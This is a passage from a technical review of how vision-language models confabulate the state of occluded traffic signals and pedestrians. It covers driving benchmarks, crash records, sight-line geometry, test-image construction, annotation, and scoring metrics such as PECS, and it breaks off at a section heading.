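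Hidden legs can also distort estimates of distance. *Occlusion for Free* (2026) compares two estimates, one based on a pedestrian's height in the image and one based on the depth of the nearest surface. In one street scene, the estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 m for a visible pedestrian, but 20.8 and 13.6 m for a partly hidden one. They differed because the visible part of the body was short, which made the person seem farther away, while the depth reading came from the object in front. The method treats such a disagreement as a sign of occlusion. It works with conventional pedestrian detectors, not VLMs, but a VLM that judged distance by height alone would also overestimate the distance.

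### Tests of hidden road users

Chahe, Naes and colleagues (2026), in *What's Hidden Matters*, tested whether VLMs can use indirect evidence on real streets. They searched nuScenes, a large collection of driving recordings, for road users with less than 40% of their area visible. They then looked for the ones that mattered to the car's route. PKL, the measure they used, compares the path that a planner would choose if it knew about everyone in the scene with the path it would choose if it knew about only some of them. The benefit of revealing a hidden road user h is

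Gain(h) = PKL(V) − PKL(V ∪ {h})

where V is the set of visible road users. A large gain means that the car would have planned differently had it known about h.

GPT-5 wrote the reference answers. For each hidden road user, it named the likely action, what was hiding the road user, and the kind of visual cue: partial visibility, the reactions of others, traces from earlier frames or telltale lights. Of 18 open models tested without extra training, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL did best, averaging 44.0% over seven categories of answer. After fine-tuning on 1,000 selected scenes, the best model reached 59.4%.

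These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5, which already had the type and location of each hidden road user. It could therefore have described evidence that the images don't contain, and a model fine-tuned on its answers could have learned to do the same. Every scene contained a hidden road user, so a model that always reported one would never have raised a false alarm. Some models may have repeated common answers. When rating how urgent the hidden road user was, two models before fine-tuning and two after it had the same accuracy, 54.8%, and the same score on a second measure. Choosing the most common urgency level every time would give exactly those two scores.

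Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, tested how driving models respond when a vehicle hides a pedestrian. They reconstructed nuScenes streets in 3D, inserted a vehicle and had a pedestrian walk out from behind it. Each scene had a matched version without the pedestrian. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, two driving models built on small VLMs, scored 0.261 and 0.390 out of 1 for planning paths that avoided the pedestrian, and 0.100 and 0.297 for slowing down on the approach, before anyone was visible.

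The planned paths match how a driver who expected nobody behind the vehicle would behave, but paths alone can't show whether the models treated that space as empty. The models also added little braking once the pedestrian had come into view, scoring 0.090 and 0.045, so a weak response to visible people accounts for some of the planned collisions.

### The view past a parked row

Simple geometry shows how late a person behind a parked vehicle comes into view. Suppose a camera is s metres to the side of a parked row's outer edge and D metres short of the far corner of the last van. A person is standing i metres inside that edge. By similar triangles, the camera can see them only if their distance beyond the corner is at least

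x = D · i / s

When the camera is 2 m to the side and 20 m short of the van's corner, a person 0.5 m inside the edge is out of sight if they stand less than 20 × 0.5 / 2 = 5 m from the van. At 30 km/h, the car covers the 20 m to the corner in 2.4 seconds.

Someone who steps out from behind a van may well be much closer to it than 5 m. A person 1 m beyond the corner comes into view only when the camera is 4 m short of the corner and 5 m short of the person. At 30 km/h, that leaves 0.6 seconds. Braking at 7 m/s² from that speed, a car needs about 5 m to stop even with no reaction time, and it has less than 5 m because its front bumper is ahead of the camera. With half a second to react, it could stop within 5 m only if it were travelling at about 20 km/h or less. Driving 3 m from the row instead of 2 m would bring the person into view 2 m earlier.

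The calculation treats the van as a solid wall and the person as a point. A real camera might see an adult's head over a low car or feet beneath it, but a tall SUV hides a small child almost completely. The scenes that Luo and colleagues built allowed more time, with 1.1 to 2.0 seconds between the pedestrian's appearance and a collision at the car's normal speed.

### Crash records

Official records show that people are hit after stepping out from behind vehicles, though the figures cover ordinary traffic, not VLMs. Transport Scotland's *Article 2* gives "crossed road masked by stationary/parked vehicle" as a factor in 13% of pedestrian accidents, compared with 51% in which the pedestrian failed to look properly. An accident can have several factors, so parked vehicles did not necessarily cause 13% of them. Transport Scotland's table of serious injuries lists the same factor for 20 pedestrians.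 Across Great Britain, 409 pedestrians died on the roads in 2024 and 5,823 were seriously injured, according to *Reported road casualties in Great Britain*.

A recent collision closely resembles the calculation. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California. The US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes five vehicles queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth through its right rear door, moved to the front of the car and ran across the road between it and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). The girl reported minor injuries.

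The queue was facing the other way, so she got out on the side away from the Waymo. The car she left probably hid the opening door, which would have been the earliest warning.

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), says that the child ran from behind a double-parked SUV, whereas the NTSB describes a queue at a stop sign. The difference matters for indirect evidence of hidden pedestrians, because people are more likely to get out of double-parked cars than out of cars waiting to move off. NHTSA also mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby during school drop-off. It is investigating whether the car drove with appropriate caution in those surroundings.

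Waymo says that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact. In a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026), the company also says, based on its own model, that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. That comparison starts when the child appeared, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would already have been going more slowly beside a queue of cars outside a school. The NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and neither agency mentions a VLM, so the crash illustrates the danger of hidden pedestrians but isn't evidence that a model invented what it couldn't see.

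### Why dense streets bring the error out

Traffic and crowds could lead a model to invent more states because they block sight lines, which hides the state of more signals, doors and pedestrians. They could also make the model more likely to guess a hidden state, through strong priors, gaps in the training data or small targets.

Geometry implies that dense streets block more sight lines. In a row of 5 m vehicles with 1.5 m gaps, a camera 2 m to the side can see someone half a metre inside a gap only from within 6 m of it. The gaps come every 6.5 m, so the camera can see that far into at most one of them at a time. The claim that more blocked views lead to more invented answers is an inference. It assumes that models don't become more cautious as occlusion becomes more obvious, but in TRAPSBench they abstained more often when a scene had an explicit occluder.

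DTPQA offers a rough check of whether busy scenes are harder in general. Its simulated streets are empty apart from the objects in question, while its real ones are cluttered. Six of the nine small models detected people more accurately in the real images. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 85.9% on the simulated images to 71.2% on the real ones, but human accuracy fell by almost as much, from 95.7% to 82.6%. The two sets also differ in their questions and label quality, so the comparison isn't clear evidence that clutter itself causes errors.

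Familiar scenes may also encourage a model to rely on its priors. DriveBench found a related effect, in which some models answered questions about movement as well with black images as with clear ones. But it is only a conjecture that priors get stronger as streets get busier. A crowded street near a school has more signs of danger than an empty road, and a model that had learned from such signs might expect a child behind a parked van. To test whether busier streets change what a model expects, researchers would have to hide the same object in the same way on quiet and busy streets.

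There is better evidence for gaps in the training data. Luo and colleagues report that their scenes of pedestrians emerging from behind vehicles are absent from the nuScenes recordings, and Chahe and colleagues say that safety-critical occlusions are rare in driving datasets. Some hidden objects are labelled. nuScenes has a visibility category for objects that are 0–40% visible, and KITTI, an older driving dataset, has a label for largely occluded pedestrians. But nuScenes often leaves distant people unlabelled even when a careful viewer can see them. In DTPQA, three of people's 23 answers (13%) about supposedly empty real images were marked wrong, probably because labels were missing. A model trained on such images learns to answer "nobody" when somebody is there.

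After five rounds of extra training with the missing scenes added to the data, AutoVLA's score for avoiding the emerging pedestrian rose from 0.261 to 0.579, and ReCogDrive's rose from 0.390 to 0.765. In test-track runs with a pedestrian dummy, ReCogDrive completed four of five safely, compared with one of five before the training. Most of the gain came from slowing down before the parked vehicle, as the car did in the training examples whether or not a pedestrian followed. Scores for braking after the pedestrian appeared rose only to 0.115 for AutoVLA and 0.185 for ReCogDrive. The models seem to have learned to be careful near objects that block the view more than to recognise signs of a hidden person.

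Results also depend on which hidden road users are in the training data. When Chahe and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on randomly chosen hidden road users, it averaged 40.5%, compared with 54.3% when they used road users who would have changed the car's plan. Studies have therefore measured how missing examples affect driving behaviour and descriptions of hidden road users, at least for small models. Whether missing examples also make a general-purpose VLM name the colour of a covered signal is conjecture, because such models also learn from web images that may contain quite different occlusions.

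The effect of small, distant targets is the best measured. In DTPQA, most models' accuracy at detecting people, counting them and naming the colour of a light fell almost linearly with distance, while humans named the colour reliably even at long range. A rough calculation shows why. If a camera with a 70-degree field of view is 50 m from a signal with 30 cm lamps, each lamp is just under 4 pixels across at the 896-pixel width that Gemma 3 uses. It fills about 0.4% of the image area covered by one visual token.

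Models overlook lamps that are tiny but uncovered, which is a different problem from an occlusion trap. The two problems probably combine in dense traffic. A long queue keeps the camera farther from the junction, and the edge of a truck may share a token with the lamp beside it, so the model could have trouble telling a covered lamp from an unlit one. This is an inference, because DTPQA varied distance without occlusion, and O-Bench varied how much of an object was hidden without testing distance.

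## How to build the test images and questions

The test builder has to keep the lamp the same size in every image and change only what stands in front of it, so that errors caused by occlusion can be told apart from errors caused by a lamp too small to read. A single street photograph isn't enough, because it shows only one arrangement of vehicles and usually nobody recorded what the hidden signal was showing. The images therefore have to be staged, edited or simulated.

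### Objects, states and matched pairs

The first step is to choose one object and list its states, with cut-offs where the state is a matter of degree. Red, yellow and green are enough for most signals. "Open" and "shut" are too coarse for a car door, because a door open by 10 cm could count as either, and that gap is the first warning a cyclist gets. For a pedestrian, the list needs a fixed moment and a fixed boundary, such as "has at least one foot on the road in this frame".

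The next step is to record or simulate the scene so that the true state is known independently of the test image. On a real street, a second camera with a synchronised clock can film the lamps from the far side of the bus. A photograph taken a few seconds later isn't good enough, because the light may have changed. A simulator can log the state directly. Each state should appear equally often, so that a model can't score well by always giving the most common answer, as some did when "going ahead" was usually right.

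The next step is to make the matched pair, with the same occluder covering the lamps in one image and standing just beside them in the other. If a van appeared only in the unanswerable images, a model could do well by abstaining whenever it saw a van. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had to rule out a similar shortcut for the questions about tables of figures in *TUBench*, a set of unanswerable questions. They covered a number that the question needed and, in a control version, one that it didn't. With 168 questions in each version, commercial models did about as well with an irrelevant number covered as with the untouched table, so they weren't treating every covered table as unanswerable.

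Moving a van can also hide or reveal something else, such as a second signal or the traffic in the side street, so both images need checking. In a simulator, the builder can render the covered image once with a red lamp and once with a green one, then subtract one from the other. If the two differ anywhere, such as in a green glow on a wet road, the picture contains evidence of the signal's state.

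Each new image changes one thing from this base. Three amounts of hiding are useful: the bus can cover only the pole, which leaves the state readable, cover the lamps but leave the rim of the housing in view, or cover the whole signal. When the whole signal is hidden, a question about the light's colour implies that there is a signal the image doesn't show, so the question may contribute as much to a wrong answer as the scene does.

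An image can include or omit indirect evidence of the signal's color. Where included, the evidence should point to red about as often as to green. If it always pointed to green, we couldn't tell whether a model that answered "probably green" was using the evidence or just its scene prior.

The same signal and bus can be shown in an ordinary setting, such as a city junction, and an unusual one, such as a lone junction in open desert. A model that gives a colour for the city image but declines to for the desert image is probably relying on what is typical of city streets. The unusual setting shouldn't add evidence about the signal's colour. Roadworks with a line of stationary cars would, because the cars suggest a red light.

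Covering every combination of these settings would take 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 images per scene, before counting the different colours of the readable lamps. Changing one factor at a time from the base image takes only five, which is enough to show the effect of each factor but not whether the factors interact.

### Photographs, composites, edits and simulations

| Source of the image | Realism | Knowledge of the true state | Signs of editing |
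|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | Highest | Only with a second camera or a signal log | None, but two photographs never match exactly |
| Composited occluder | High if size, light and edges fit | The original photograph shows it | Cut edges, missing shadows |
| Generative edit | Often high at first glance | The original shows it, if the edit changed nothing else | Changes outside the intended area |
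| Simulation | Lower | Exact | None, though the whole scene looks artificial |

A camera on a tripod can produce nearly natural pairs of images, because a passing bus is beside the signal in one frame and in front of it a moment later. But other cars move between the frames, and their positions may be evidence of the signal's colour.

Compositing avoids this by adding only the occluder. Liu and colleagues chose it for O-Bench over having an image-editing model redraw the picture, because they needed the occluder's exact outline and an unchanged image outside the covered area. They also avoided the random pasting used in some earlier datasets, which produces implausible scenes. Most of their composites still failed the manual checks, for reasons such as blurry edges, unrealistic positions or objects too heavily hidden to recognise. A signal test would need to keep some of the heavily hidden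 ones, since a wholly covered signal is one of its settings.

Generative editing is quicker but less reliable. In *Certainly Uncertain*, Chandu, Li and colleagues (2024) used one program to outline the object a question was about and another to paint background over it, then treated the original question as unanswerable. One of the researchers checked about 6,000 test samples made this way and found roughly 1,200 invalid. A sample can be invalid because the first program outlines the wrong object or the second doesn't fully remove it. If the samples aren't checked, a model could be marked wrong for correctly describing something still in the picture.

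Editing can also leave traces that models learn to associate with missing evidence. Chandu and colleagues tested for this by painting out random objects unrelated to the question. Performance didn't change significantly, so they left these images out of the final set. Keeping such controls is safer for a new test, which here means using the same tool to add the bus to both images of a pair.

Simulation gives the most control. Pramono and colleagues point out that newly generated scenes can't have appeared in a model's training data. They also describe their simulated scenes as easier than real video, so a model that does well on them could still fail on a street. Simulated pairs also need checking by hand, because some of those in TRAPSBench were faulty. The most practical approach is probably to simulate the full range of variations, then use a smaller set of composites or tripod photographs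 to test whether the results hold for real streets.

### Natural occluders and black rectangles

A black rectangle over the lamps can hide the same pixels as a van, but it tests something different. Streets don't normally contain black rectangles, so a model can detect that somebody has covered something without understanding the scene. A van is normal on a street, so to detect that it hides the lamps, a model has to infer that the van is nearer than the signal and that the signal continues behind it. The rectangle therefore mainly tests how a model responds to an obvious gap, while the van also tests whether the model detects the gap.

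Vans and crowds that hide a signal can also be evidence of its state. A van with its brake lights on may be waiting at a red light. People standing at the kerb and facing the road may be waiting for traffic that has a green light. The gaps in a crowd also shift from frame to frame, so a sliver of the lamp may show between two heads. The builder should choose an occluder without such cues or list them as indirect evidence.

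Three versions of each image would measure the difference directly, with the same lamps covered by a van, a solid black shape with the van's outline, or a plain rectangle. If a model names a colour behind the van but abstains for the black shape, the van's natural appearance led it to invent the colour. The tests described so far don't allow this comparison. O-Bench used only natural-looking occluders, and CAPTURE, the counting test with patterns of objects, used only black boxes. *UNK-VQA* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) blacked out whole objects by setting their pixels to zero.

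### Writing the answer key

The answer key should record only what people can tell from the occluded image, even though the builder knows the true state. Otherwise, a model that answers "green" for a hidden green lamp would get credit for a lucky guess.

Three labels are enough. An image is "visible" if people can read the state directly from the part that shows it. It is "inferable" if that part is hidden but something else in the image makes one state much more likely than the others. It is "undeterminable" if that part is hidden and nothing else in the image makes one state much more likely.

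"Much more likely" needs a cut-off, and any figure is somewhat arbitrary. With a cut-off of 90% and the invented numbers from the earlier example, a signal with moving cross traffic would be inferable (95% red) and one beside an empty side street would be undeterminable (72% green). Annotators can't calculate such probabilities, but they can name the fact they relied on and say whether it would probably be different if the light were another colour. "Lights are usually green" fails this test because it is just as true when the light is red.

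TUBench shows why two labels are too few. It classes a question as unanswerable if an average person couldn't answer it by looking at the image. This sensibly excludes private knowledge, such as what a witness to the scene would remember or, for a signal, what a local driver would know about how the lights at that junction are timed. But the benchmark also classes "Is the TV screen larger than 15 inches?" as unanswerable for a picture of a furnished living room, where many people could make a good estimate from the furniture. A model that answered "probably, judging by the cabinet" would be marked wrong for a reasonable inference.

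The same problem may affect some of the TRAPSBench results. When asked whether a block slides off a surface, no model abstained under the standard instructions, and permission to abstain raised the average abstention rate to only 3.8%. Pramono and colleagues attribute this to strong expectations about how blocks behave. If the visible part of the video also made one outcome much more likely, some of those answers were inferences, and an answer key with only "answer" and "abstain" can't distinguish them from guesses.

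A question can still be determinable when part of what it asks about is hidden. One TUBench photograph shows five people cutting a ribbon. Two are wearing black shoes and the other three people's shoes are out of sight, so nobody can tell whether all five are wearing black shoes. If one of the visible pairs had been brown, the answer would have been "no", whatever the others were wearing. Annotators therefore have to judge the question and the whole image together.

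### Disagreement between annotators

Each annotator should see only one image from a pair, because anyone who has seen the uncovered lamp already knows the answer. Annotators should work separately and without access to the true state. They should give a label, a confidence rating and the visible fact that supports any inference.

UNK-VQA used much of this procedure. At least three crowd workers judged whether each question was answerable, and the majority decided. Workers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and picked a reason if they thought the question was unanswerable. The most common reason was that the question was unclear, which a majority vote alone would not have shown. In some cases, the problem may have been the wording more than the image, since two of the five methods that Guo and colleagues used to make questions unanswerable changed the text.

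Three annotators are rather few. If each independently mislabels one image in five, a majority of three will be wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. More votes won't help when all the annotators make the same mistake, such as missing a faint reflection of the lamp in a shop window. The builder knows the true state and can look for such reflections.

It is worth finding out why a vote was split before counting it. One annotator may have spotted a sliver of lit lamp that the others missed, in which case the builder should relabel the image or cover the lamp properly. If somebody misread the question, it needs rewriting. Sometimes annotators agree on the facts and still weigh them differently, for example when a car ahead could be either starting to move or stopping. Such an image is borderline, and it is better to keep all the votes and report it separately than to force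 it under one label. (In TUBench, three reviewers with PhDs checked the newly written questions, and any question that more than half of them found faulty was dropped. This removes bad questions but doesn't identify borderline ones.)

### Four wordings for one hidden signal

The same image can give different results depending on the question. A signal whose lamps are hidden could come with each of these:

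- Neutral: "Describe the signal."
- Presupposing: "What colour is the light?"
- Forced choice: "Is the light red, yellow or green? Reply with one word."
- With permission: "What colour is the light? If the image does not show this, reply 'cannot tell'."

The neutral wording tests whether a model invents a colour or mentions the bus when nothing pushes it to do either. It needs more images than the other wordings because many replies may describe the pole and housing but not the colour. The presupposing wording, which is probably what a passenger would ask, implies that the model can see the light's colour. Comparing replies to the two wordings shows how much that implication contributes to the error.

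Abstaining on the forced-choice question would break the instructions, so an answer of "green" is poor evidence of confabulation. Over many scenes, though, the answers show which state the model expects. The order of the colours should rotate, because if red always comes first, a habit of picking the first option could look like an expectation of red. *Unsolvable Problem Detection* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) rotated the options in its multiple-choice questions and counted a model as correct only if it was right in every order.

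The wording with permission shows whether a model can recognise the missing evidence when prompted to look for it. It differs from the presupposing wording by one sentence, so a change in the replies can be attributed to that sentence. A similar added sentence made most models in TRAPSBench abstain far more often on hidden outcomes.

Small differences in how a prompt permits a model to reject the given answers can greatly affect its responses. Miyai and colleagues deleted the correct option from multiple-choice questions and compared three prompts. One gave no hint, one added the option "None of the above", and one added an instruction to choose that answer if all the options were wrong. A model got credit only if it also answered the original question correctly.

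| Question pairs answered correctly (%) | No hint | Extra option | Extra instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 0.6 | 38.8 | 37.1 |
| CogVLM 17B | 0.5 | 39.3 | 3.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 53.2 | 29.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-4V | 49.0 | 50.5 | 56.1 |

The extra option helped CogVLM and hurt LLaVA-NeXT 34B. But the prompt with that option also told models to reply directly with a letter, an instruction that had made models worse at detecting unsolvable questions in preliminary runs. The middle column therefore reflects both changes. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are useful mainly as a warning about prompts.

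*VisionTrap* has a similar problem. GPT-4.1 abstained on 14% of the questions about fictional and mythological figures when it had four answer options, and on 79% without them. Both prompts told it to return 5 if it was uncertain, but the prompt without options still asked for an option number and mentioned only 5. LLaVA 7B abstained on about 97% of the unanswerable questions with that prompt, but also on about 97% of 1,000 ordinary, answerable ones. The prompt's wording probably produced many of these abstentions.

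The reply format can also affect how often a model correctly abstains. When Pramono and colleagues asked for structured output, with a field for reasons and then one for the answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rate of correct abstention rose from 49% to 54%, while LLaVA-NeXT-Video's fell from 35% to 15%. The four wordings should therefore use the same format wherever possible. Each should go in a new conversation so that one answer doesn't influence the next.

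The name used for the object can also reveal its state. Liu and colleagues rewrote labels that described what models were supposed to work out, such as "an old, rusted truck with a missing front bumper", shortening the average label from 6.6 words to 2.1. "The signal where the cars are waiting" would also reveal too much, because it implies that the light is red.

### Existing sets of unanswerable questions

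Five existing sets offer useful methods, but none is a ready-made test of occlusion traps on streets.

| Set | How it makes a question unanswerable | What it lacks for street scenes |
|---|---|---|
| UNK-VQA | Replaces a noun, negates the question, swaps the image, blacks out an object or covers it with another part of the image | A natural occluder that hides only the state-bearing part |
| TUBench | Asks about hidden, unclear or out-of-frame details in photographs; alters code, geometry problems and tables | A matching photograph with the detail in view |
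| VisionTrap | Asks about impossible objects, hybrids of animals and objects, and fictional figures | A true state that somebody could check |
| CertainlyUncertain | Paints out the relevant object; has GPT-4 write unanswerable questions from captions | An object that is still there behind something |
| MM-UPD | Removes the correct option, or swaps the options or the image | Any hidden evidence |

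A good reply to an unanswerable question depends on why it is unanswerable. If CertainlyUncertain's method removed a traffic light and the question asked for its colour, the best reply would be that there is no traffic light in the picture. If a bus hides the light instead, the light still has a colour, and a second camera could show it. No camera could answer VisionTrap's question about what a mechanical horse consumes, because that question has no true answer.

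TUBench comes closest because it includes natural occlusion in ordinary photographs. Four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, correctly classed 50–59% of its occlusion questions as unanswerable. The figure was 80–87% for questions where the image gave no indication of the answer, such as whether a street sign lights up at night. Judging by the published percentages, only 34 of the 250 unanswerable questions about photographs involved occlusion, so a difference of a few points between models means little.

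He and colleagues also tested the effect of swapping the image instead. They took 50 of their unanswerable questions, which the four models classed correctly 60–84% of the time with the original images. The models classed 88–94% correctly with a similar-looking image that lacked some of the objects in the question, and 96–98% with a random image. A test built by swapping images would therefore make these models look much more cautious than they are when the object is present but a detail is hidden.

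### A complete signal item

The following item uses a simulated junction. The camera is in a car 15 m from a signal with 30 cm lamps. With a 70-degree field of view, each lamp is about 27 pixels wide in an image 1,920 pixels across, and about 13 pixels wide after a model shrinks the image to 896. Only one signal faces the lane. A single-decker bus is stopped at a bus stop beside the lane, so its being stationary is weak evidence about the light. The junction is empty except where the table adds traffic.

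| Image | Contents | True state | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Bus beside the lamps, covering only part of the pole | Red, yellow, green | Visible |
| 4 | Bus over the lamps, top rim of the housing in view | Any of the three | Undeterminable |
| 5 | As 4, with two cars and a cyclist crossing from the side street | Red | Inferable, probably red |
| 6 | As 4, with a car from the same lane driving through the junction | Green | Inferable, probably green |
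| 7 | Bus over the whole signal | Any of the three | Undeterminable, no signal in view |
| 8 | As 4, at a lone junction in open desert | Any of the three | Undeterminable |
| 9 | As 8, with the bus beside the lamps | Red | Visible |
| 10 | As 1, with a black rectangle over the lamps | Any of the three | Undeterminable |

For images 4, 7, 8 and 10, the builder renders the scene in all three colours and confirms that the results are identical. Image 9 tests whether the model can read the signal in the desert at all. Without this check, its reply to image 8 would be hard to interpret.

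The labels are provisional until at least five annotators per image have confirmed them. Annotators are most likely to disagree about image 6, because the car could have entered the junction just before the light changed. If they don't accept "probably green", the builder could add a second car just crossing the stop line.

Each image is shown with all four wordings. One of these, the forced choice, runs three times so that each colour is listed first once, which makes six prompts per image and 60 for the item. The stored record should include the camera position, the true state, the bus's outline, the percentage of each lamp that is hidden, the annotators' votes and reasons, and the exact prompts.

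For image 5, the record would give the true state as red, the lamps as 100% hidden, and the crossing cars and cyclist as the indirect evidence. Its model answer would be "A bus hides the lamps, but traffic is crossing in front of us, so the light is probably red." The reply "The light is red" names the right colour, but the record should mark it as a claim to have seen a hidden lamp.

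## How to score the test and read the result

The obvious score for a test of traffic signals is how often the model names the right colour. When a bus hides the lamps and nothing else in view depends on the colour, this score is meaningless, because the image has the same pixels whichever lamp is lit. The model's answers can't depend on the true state, so its expected accuracy is

Σ q(s) · π(s)

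where q(s) is the share of these items on which it answers s, and π(s) is the share on which s is true. If 55% of the hidden lights in a test are green, a model that always answers "green" scores 55%. If the builder changes the mix so that only 20% are green, the same model scores 20%. And if the three colours are equally common, every model that always names a colour can expect to score a third. Accuracy on these items therefore measures only how well the model's habit matches the test's mix of states.

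### Four rates to report

The useful scores come from keeping the visible and the undeterminable images apart.

| Rate | Counted | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Replies that name the right state | All visible items |
| Abstention on hidden items | Replies that say the image doesn't settle it | All undeterminable items |
| False abstention | Replies that say the image doesn't settle it | All visible items |
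| Expected-state share | Confabulations that name the expected state | All confabulations |

The last rate shows whether the invented answers follow a habit. If a model invents a colour 80 times and 60 of those answers are green, the share is 75%, against about 33% for a model that picks colours at random. The tester has to choose the expected state beforehand, for instance from the forced-choice replies to a separate set of scenes. If the tester instead uses whichever colour is most common in the answers being scored, the share can never fall below a third and will look like a habit even when there is none.

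Abstentions and confabulations may not add up to 100%, because some replies, such as "Probably green" with no reason given, are neither. These are best counted separately. Images where the hidden state can be inferred also need their own count, which should separate answers labelled as inferences from abstentions and from claims to have seen the hidden lamp.

### PECS

Pramono and colleagues combine the first three rates in the Penalized Epistemic Calibration Score, or PECS:

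PECS = accuracy × max(0, abstention on hidden items − false abstention)

The difference in the brackets measures how selectively a model abstains. It is zero for a model that abstains equally often whether or not the evidence is there. A model that always abstains also scores zero, because its accuracy is zero.

In the paper's own tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest PECS without permission to abstain, at 0.292. GPT-5 Pro answered 72% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 63% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but scored only 0.126 because it rarely abstained. With permission to abstain, Gemini 3.1 Pro on a low reasoning budget had the highest score, at 0.568.

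Because PECS is a single number, it can't distinguish a model that reads every visible lamp correctly but never abstains from one that never answers. Both score zero, though most people would find the first far more useful. PECS also penalises false abstention twice, because answering "can't tell" for a readable light lowers both the accuracy and the difference in the brackets.

The order of averaging also affects the score. Pramono and colleagues calculate PECS for each of the four sets of videos and then average the results, which gives Gemma 4 E4B a score of 0.160. Averaging its rates across the sets first would give about 0.19. Gemma abstained most on the sets where its accuracy was lowest, so it rarely did well on both measures in the same set. A tester who pools results from quiet and busy junctions could hide the same pattern.

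### Which model is the better driver's aid?

Suppose that two invented models each answer 100 visible and 100 undeterminable items. Model A reads 90 of the visible lights correctly and abstains on two, but it also abstains on only 20 of the hidden ones. Model B reads 70 correctly, abstains on 20 visible lights and abstains on 80 hidden ones. Their scores are

A: 0.90 × (0.20 − 0.02) = 0.162

B: 0.70 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.42

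B does much better on PECS. But the test has as many hidden lights as visible ones, and a real route probably doesn't. The table shows what a driver would hear in answer to 1,000 questions, assuming both models always invent "green" and 45% of the hidden lights are red or yellow.

| Per 1,000 questions | A, 5% hidden | B, 5% hidden | A, 20% hidden | B, 20% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible lights read correctly | 855 | 665 | 720 | 560 |
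| Needless "can't tell" | 19 | 190 | 16 | 160 |
| False colours | 94 | about 100 | 136 | 98 |

When 5% of the lights are hidden, A is better on every row. B abstains more often on hidden lights, but there are too few of them to make up for its slightly higher rate of misreading visible ones (10% against 8%). The two models give the same number of false colours when about 7% of the lights are hidden. At 20%, B gives 38 fewer false colours but 144 more needless abstentions, so it is the better aid if a false colour is at least four times as bad as a needless "can't tell", as it surely is on a road.

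The answer also depends on who uses the aid. A sighted driver can look up after a "can't tell", but may switch the aid off if it gives that answer for one readable light in five. For a blind pedestrian, a false "green" could be fatal, while waiting through another cycle of the lights takes a minute or two. If I had to choose between these two, I would choose B for the pedestrian on a route with many buses, but both misread far too many visible lights for anyone to rely on them.

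PECS also treats a false "green" and a false "red" alike, so the number of false greens belongs next to the score.

### The price of an abstention

Some scores give abstentions partial credit instead. In *VB*, Tripathi (2026) tested nine models on what is visible in photographs taken on and around a university campus. The photographs come in pairs that differ by one physical change, such as moving an object that blocks the view. Each has a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the room number clearly visible in this photo?" Models could answer yes, no or "abstain", and had to state their confidence. In the main part of the score, a correct answer scores the stated confidence (from 0 to 1), an abstention scores 0.25 and a wrong answer scores 0.

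GPT-5 was right on 85.1% of the items it answered, the best result of the nine models. But it abstained on 78 of the 300 items and scored 0.625 overall. GPT-4o was right on 83.1% of the items it answered, abstained on only 16 and scored 0.728.

This ranking depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. The published percentages work out to about 189 right and 33 wrong answers for GPT-5, and about 236 right and 48 wrong for GPT-4o. If we ignore stated confidence and the smaller parts of the score, and keep the 0.25 points for abstaining, GPT-5 would overtake GPT-4o if each wrong answer lost more than about 2.1 points. A tester who thinks a false "green" deserves a larger penalty than that would rank GPT-5 higher.

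All 300 items have a definite answer, so every abstention is a false one, and a model can't earn credit for abstaining when it should. Some of GPT-5's abstentions may result from how the items are labelled. If something covers the room number, the expected answer to the question above is "no", but a model could understandably choose "abstain" because it can't read the number. GPT-5's false abstention rate was 26% here but at most 3% on the occlusion videos of Pramono and colleagues, even when it was allowed to abstain. The rate evidently depends on the questions and instructions, so a figure from one test shouldn't be applied to another.

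### Scoring both images of a pair

Pair accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model reads the visible lamp and abstains on the covered one. It has to be counted directly, because separate rates for visible and hidden items don't show how often a model succeeds on both images of the same scene. With rates of 90% and 20%, Model A could get both right in anywhere from 10% to 20% of pairs. For Model B, the range is 50% to 70%.

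*VisualFLIP* (2026) scores pairs this way. Both images in a pair come with the same question, but a change to the deciding evidence changes the correct answer, and the model sees each image independently. This can expose a model that does respectably on single images but fails to update its answer when the evidence changes. If the visible lamp in a matched pair of signals is green, a model that says "green" both times gets one of the two images right but fails the pair.

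### Sampling error

A rate from a small test can be far from the model's true rate. The Wilson interval is a standard way to show by how much. For a measured rate p on n items, its limits are

[ p + z²/2n ± z · √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. If a model abstains on 20 of 100 hidden items, the interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Another model that abstained on 28 of 100 might therefore be no more cautious. With 80 abstentions in 400 items, the interval narrows to 16–24%, so it takes about four times as many items to halve the uncertainty.

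The formula assumes that the items are independent, but images of the same junction are not. Suppose the 100 items come from ten junctions and the model responds the same way to all ten images of each. The test then contains only ten independent observations, and two abstentions in ten give an interval of about 6% to 51%. Similarly, the 60 prompts produced by the junction item described earlier all come from one junction. New junctions add more information than new versions of an old one. A tester can account for the dependence between items from the same scene by resampling whole scenes when calculating the interval.

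Accuracy on hidden items should be used only to check the test itself, and the interval helps with this. If the three colours are equally common, forced-choice answers to undeterminable items should be right about a third of the time. If a model gets 45 of 100 right, the interval is roughly 36–55%, which excludes a third. A reflection, the wording or some other clue is probably revealing the colour, although if the tester checks many models, one may have scored this high by chance.

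### A case where covering the image lowered the hallucination rate

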